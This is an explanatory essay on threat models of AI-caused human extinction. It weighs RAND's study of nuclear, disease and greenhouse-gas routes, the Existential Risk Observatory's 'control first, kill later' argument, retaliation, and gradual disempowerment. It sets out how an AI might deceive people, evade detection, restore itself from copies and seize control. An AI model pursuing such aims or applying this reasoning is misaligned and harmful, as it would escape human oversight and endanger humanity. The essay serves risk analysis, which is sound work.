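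Vermeer's team expected some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. There are not enough warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The asteroid comparison is weak evidence by itself, since a smaller ash cloud might still ruin enough harvests to starve most people.

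The team considered disease a plausible extinction threat. It thought an engineered attack could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still spare more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 people out of 8 billion, an attack would have to kill 99.99995 percent.

But those 800,000 survivors would be thinly scattered. A city of a million would have about 100, with no power or medical care, so fewer than 800,000 people could form lasting communities. Groups that had isolated themselves early would have a much better chance, because they would still have their families, tools and leaders. An AI would have to find and kill these groups after most of the people who kept its computers running had died. RAND could not determine whether this was a likely extinction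 risk, but did not rule it out.

Climate change at its present pace would not be enough, since people could move as far as the poles. But there are much stronger greenhouse gases than carbon dioxide. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tons of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND called this "a true extinction threat" that could potentially disprove its hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would add.

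Heating of this kind would have several of the eight properties. It would reach every country, need no target list and last for hundreds or thousands of years. But it would be slow, so an attacker would have to hide a huge industrial effort from governments that could bomb the factories.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction:

- The objective of causing it.
- Control over important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
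- The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection.
- The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps by accident. He opposes halting AI development and would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the strongest greenhouse gases, watch for new diseases and fund AI safety research.

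### Combining methods

An attacker could also combine methods, using one to reach the people another missed. The Sociable quotes RAND as saying that a disease might not need to stay more than 99 percent lethal if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centers. A much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

How much a second method adds depends on whether people who survive the first are also likely to survive the second. A disease that spared one person in 10,000 would leave 800,000 of 8 billion people alive. A second method that independently spared one in 100 would reduce them to about 8,000. But if the 800,000 were mainly on remote islands that the second method also missed, most of them could survive both.

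A combined plan also has more steps that can go wrong. If it uses three methods and each covers a gap the others leave, all three must work. When each has an 80 percent chance of working, the plan has only a 51 percent chance.

### How much RAND's result proves

The word "conclusively" made RAND's hypothesis easy to defend. A scenario can be fairly likely without being conclusive, so failing to find a conclusive one is only weak evidence that extinction is unlikely.

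Vermeer has since become more critical of people who forecast extinction. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he calls such forecasts "prophecies" that depend on assumptions nobody can test. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a similar point to Scripps News, saying that it must be possible to disprove a scientific claim. This is a good objection to precise figures, such as the estimate by Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, but it also applies to the claim that humanity would survive, which nobody can test either.

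More cautious assessments treat the danger as small but real. *Extinction of the human species* says extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out. An October 2026 study in *The Lancet* names nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as extinction threats this century but considers both unlikely, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026).

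### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to draw public attention to such dangers, replied to RAND a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that the researchers had given no reason why a superintelligent AI would limit itself to the three methods they had thought of.

Its main objection was that an AI could take control first and kill people later, by any means and over any length of time. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, then surrendered. The Observatory calculated that Germany gained control by killing about 0.01 percent of the population.

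The figure leaves out more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the invasion, though it would still be below 0.05 percent if they were included. A bigger problem with the example is that the Dutch could not destroy German cities in return, and a German army was already in the country. A nuclear-armed country can choose to retaliate instead of surrendering. The Observatory's route therefore still has to begin by disarming such a country, deterring it or persuading it not to fire.

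The argument is stronger against RAND's fourth requirement. An AI that kills people quickly has to manage without human maintenance almost at once, while one that rules them can make them run its power stations and chip factories until machines are ready to take over. It might not need force at first, since the Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money online and hire people.

One reader defended RAND, pointing out that it had deliberately studied only methods of mass killing and that the Observatory had offered no concrete alternative. The answer on the same page was that past genocides show how easily a ruler can kill a population it already controls, even with simple technology, and that the ruler would be in "no hurry" because its control would probably be permanent.

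A good deal depends on that last assumption. Suppose a ruler that intends to kill its subjects has a chance *s* each year of finishing the job and a chance *f* of losing control first. The chance that it eventually succeeds is

*s* / (*s* + *f*).

If *s* is 1 percent and *f* is 10 percent, the ruler has a 9 percent chance of succeeding. If *f* is only 0.1 percent, the chance is 91 percent, although the ruler would take about 90 years on average to either succeed or fail. Germany held the Netherlands for five years, until Allied armies drove it out. An AI that ruled the whole world would have no outside enemy and would not grow old, but nobody has evidence about how stable its rule would be.

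### Attackers that can absorb retaliation

Retaliation deters only an attacker that has something to lose. An attacker that would lose a hundred times as much from failure as it would gain from success needs a 99 percent chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. If it would lose only a tenth as much as it would gain, it needs a 9 percent chance.

A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that an AI could restore itself from surviving copies, and thought the AI might accept losing 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything. If the remaining 1 percent doubled every year, it would regain its original size in less than seven years.

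This assumes that the surviving 1 percent includes working computers and the means to make more, but only a few factories make the most advanced chips. A defender might so deter such an attacker by threatening chip factories and power stations, which are far more concentrated than people. The example also requires the enemy to lose everything. If some of the enemy's people survive, they can rebuild too, or attack what is left of the AI.

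Governments could also come to fear retaliation less. According to the post, once machines do most of a country's work, its leaders will have less practical reason to protect civilians and may take more risks in a crisis. This would apply most to leaders who are safe themselves and do not depend on voters.

Some attackers might escape retaliation because nobody can identify or find them. In a RAND exercise, participants advised the US president after a fictional cyberattack. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had no known motive and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, damaging economies, armed forces and society. American missiles would have been intact but of little use, because the agents had no capital city to destroy and were running partly on the victims' own computers.

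Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country that won the race to superintelligence might try to rule the others, but that the superintelligence could escape the country's control and rule instead. A rival able to deter the winning government might be unable to deter the superintelligence.

### Routes that avoid a single blow

A patient attacker does not need to act quickly. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes "salami-slicing", in which a country with a large technological lead makes a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war. The leading country could also weaken its rival's industry and research with propaganda and deniable attacks.

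The attacker would struggle to know which demand will provoke retaliation. If each demand carries a 2 percent chance of nuclear retaliation, the attacker has a 67 percent chance of making 20 demands safely, but only a 36 percent chance of making 50. According to the post, an AI might improve these odds by predicting or manipulating the rival's leaders, but those leaders would probably have AI advisers of their own, which would make them harder to fool.

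A country might not have to make demands. In the post's scenario, the United States and China fill their territory with factories that build more factories, and Russia's economy becomes insignificant beside theirs. Russia would keep its nuclear weapons but lose most of its other influence. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, partly because of the cost of its arms race with the United States, even though its nuclear arsenal was intact. But Russia remained independent and able to deter an invasion, so a country can outgrow a rival without gaining control of it.

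Other gradual routes involve no attacker. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux describes AI as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" whose harms build up and weaken institutions, even without superintelligence. His colleague Jonathan Welburn fears that AI's owners will gain most of the wealth and decision-making power. He expects this to be temporary, though it could last for generations.

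The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI can supply these instead, people may lose influence even though nobody attacks them and each step seems useful at the time. One of its coauthors, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thinks AI could cause human extinction, either this way or through a sudden takeover, and that such an outcome may be more likely than not.

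Slow change, unlike a single blow, gives people time to adapt, but they can use that time only if they recognize the danger and still have the power to respond. Missile submarines and bunkers do not protect their owners from losing influence gradually if the owners accept each step.

### What each aim requires

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use AI "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. A technology would need different properties to cause each outcome.

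| Property | Disarming a state | Ruling a society | Ending a species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Every usable weapon | Cities and main institutions | Every group able to sustain itself |
| Works despite protection | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Needs no target list | Only for forces the attacker cannot find | No | Almost certainly |
| Shared weakness | Yes, or a separate method for each kind of force | Helpful | Yes, or several methods |
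| Speed | Minutes to hours | Only if the society can retaliate | Only if people can fight back |
| Persistence | Until the war is over | As long as the rule lasts | Until the last groups die out |
| Attacker is immune | Yes, unless it accepts the losses | Yes, and the economy must survive too | Only if the attacker wants to survive |
| Confidence without a full test | Very high | Lower, if it can try again | Lower, if it can try again |

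Disarming a state involves the fewest targets, perhaps a few hundred, but allows the least time and almost no mistakes.

A ruler needs a working economy. A ruler also needs police, informers or machines that can stay for decades, and these are hard to deliver in a single blow.

A technology would need the greatest reach to cause extinction, because a few isolated villages might be enough to continue the species. But if the survivors cannot strike back, the attacker can take as long as it likes to look for them.

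If an attacker pursued the three aims in order, its technology would need fewer properties at each stage. It would no longer have to act quickly once it had disarmed its rivals. After it began governing them, it could use their population registers to target almost everyone.
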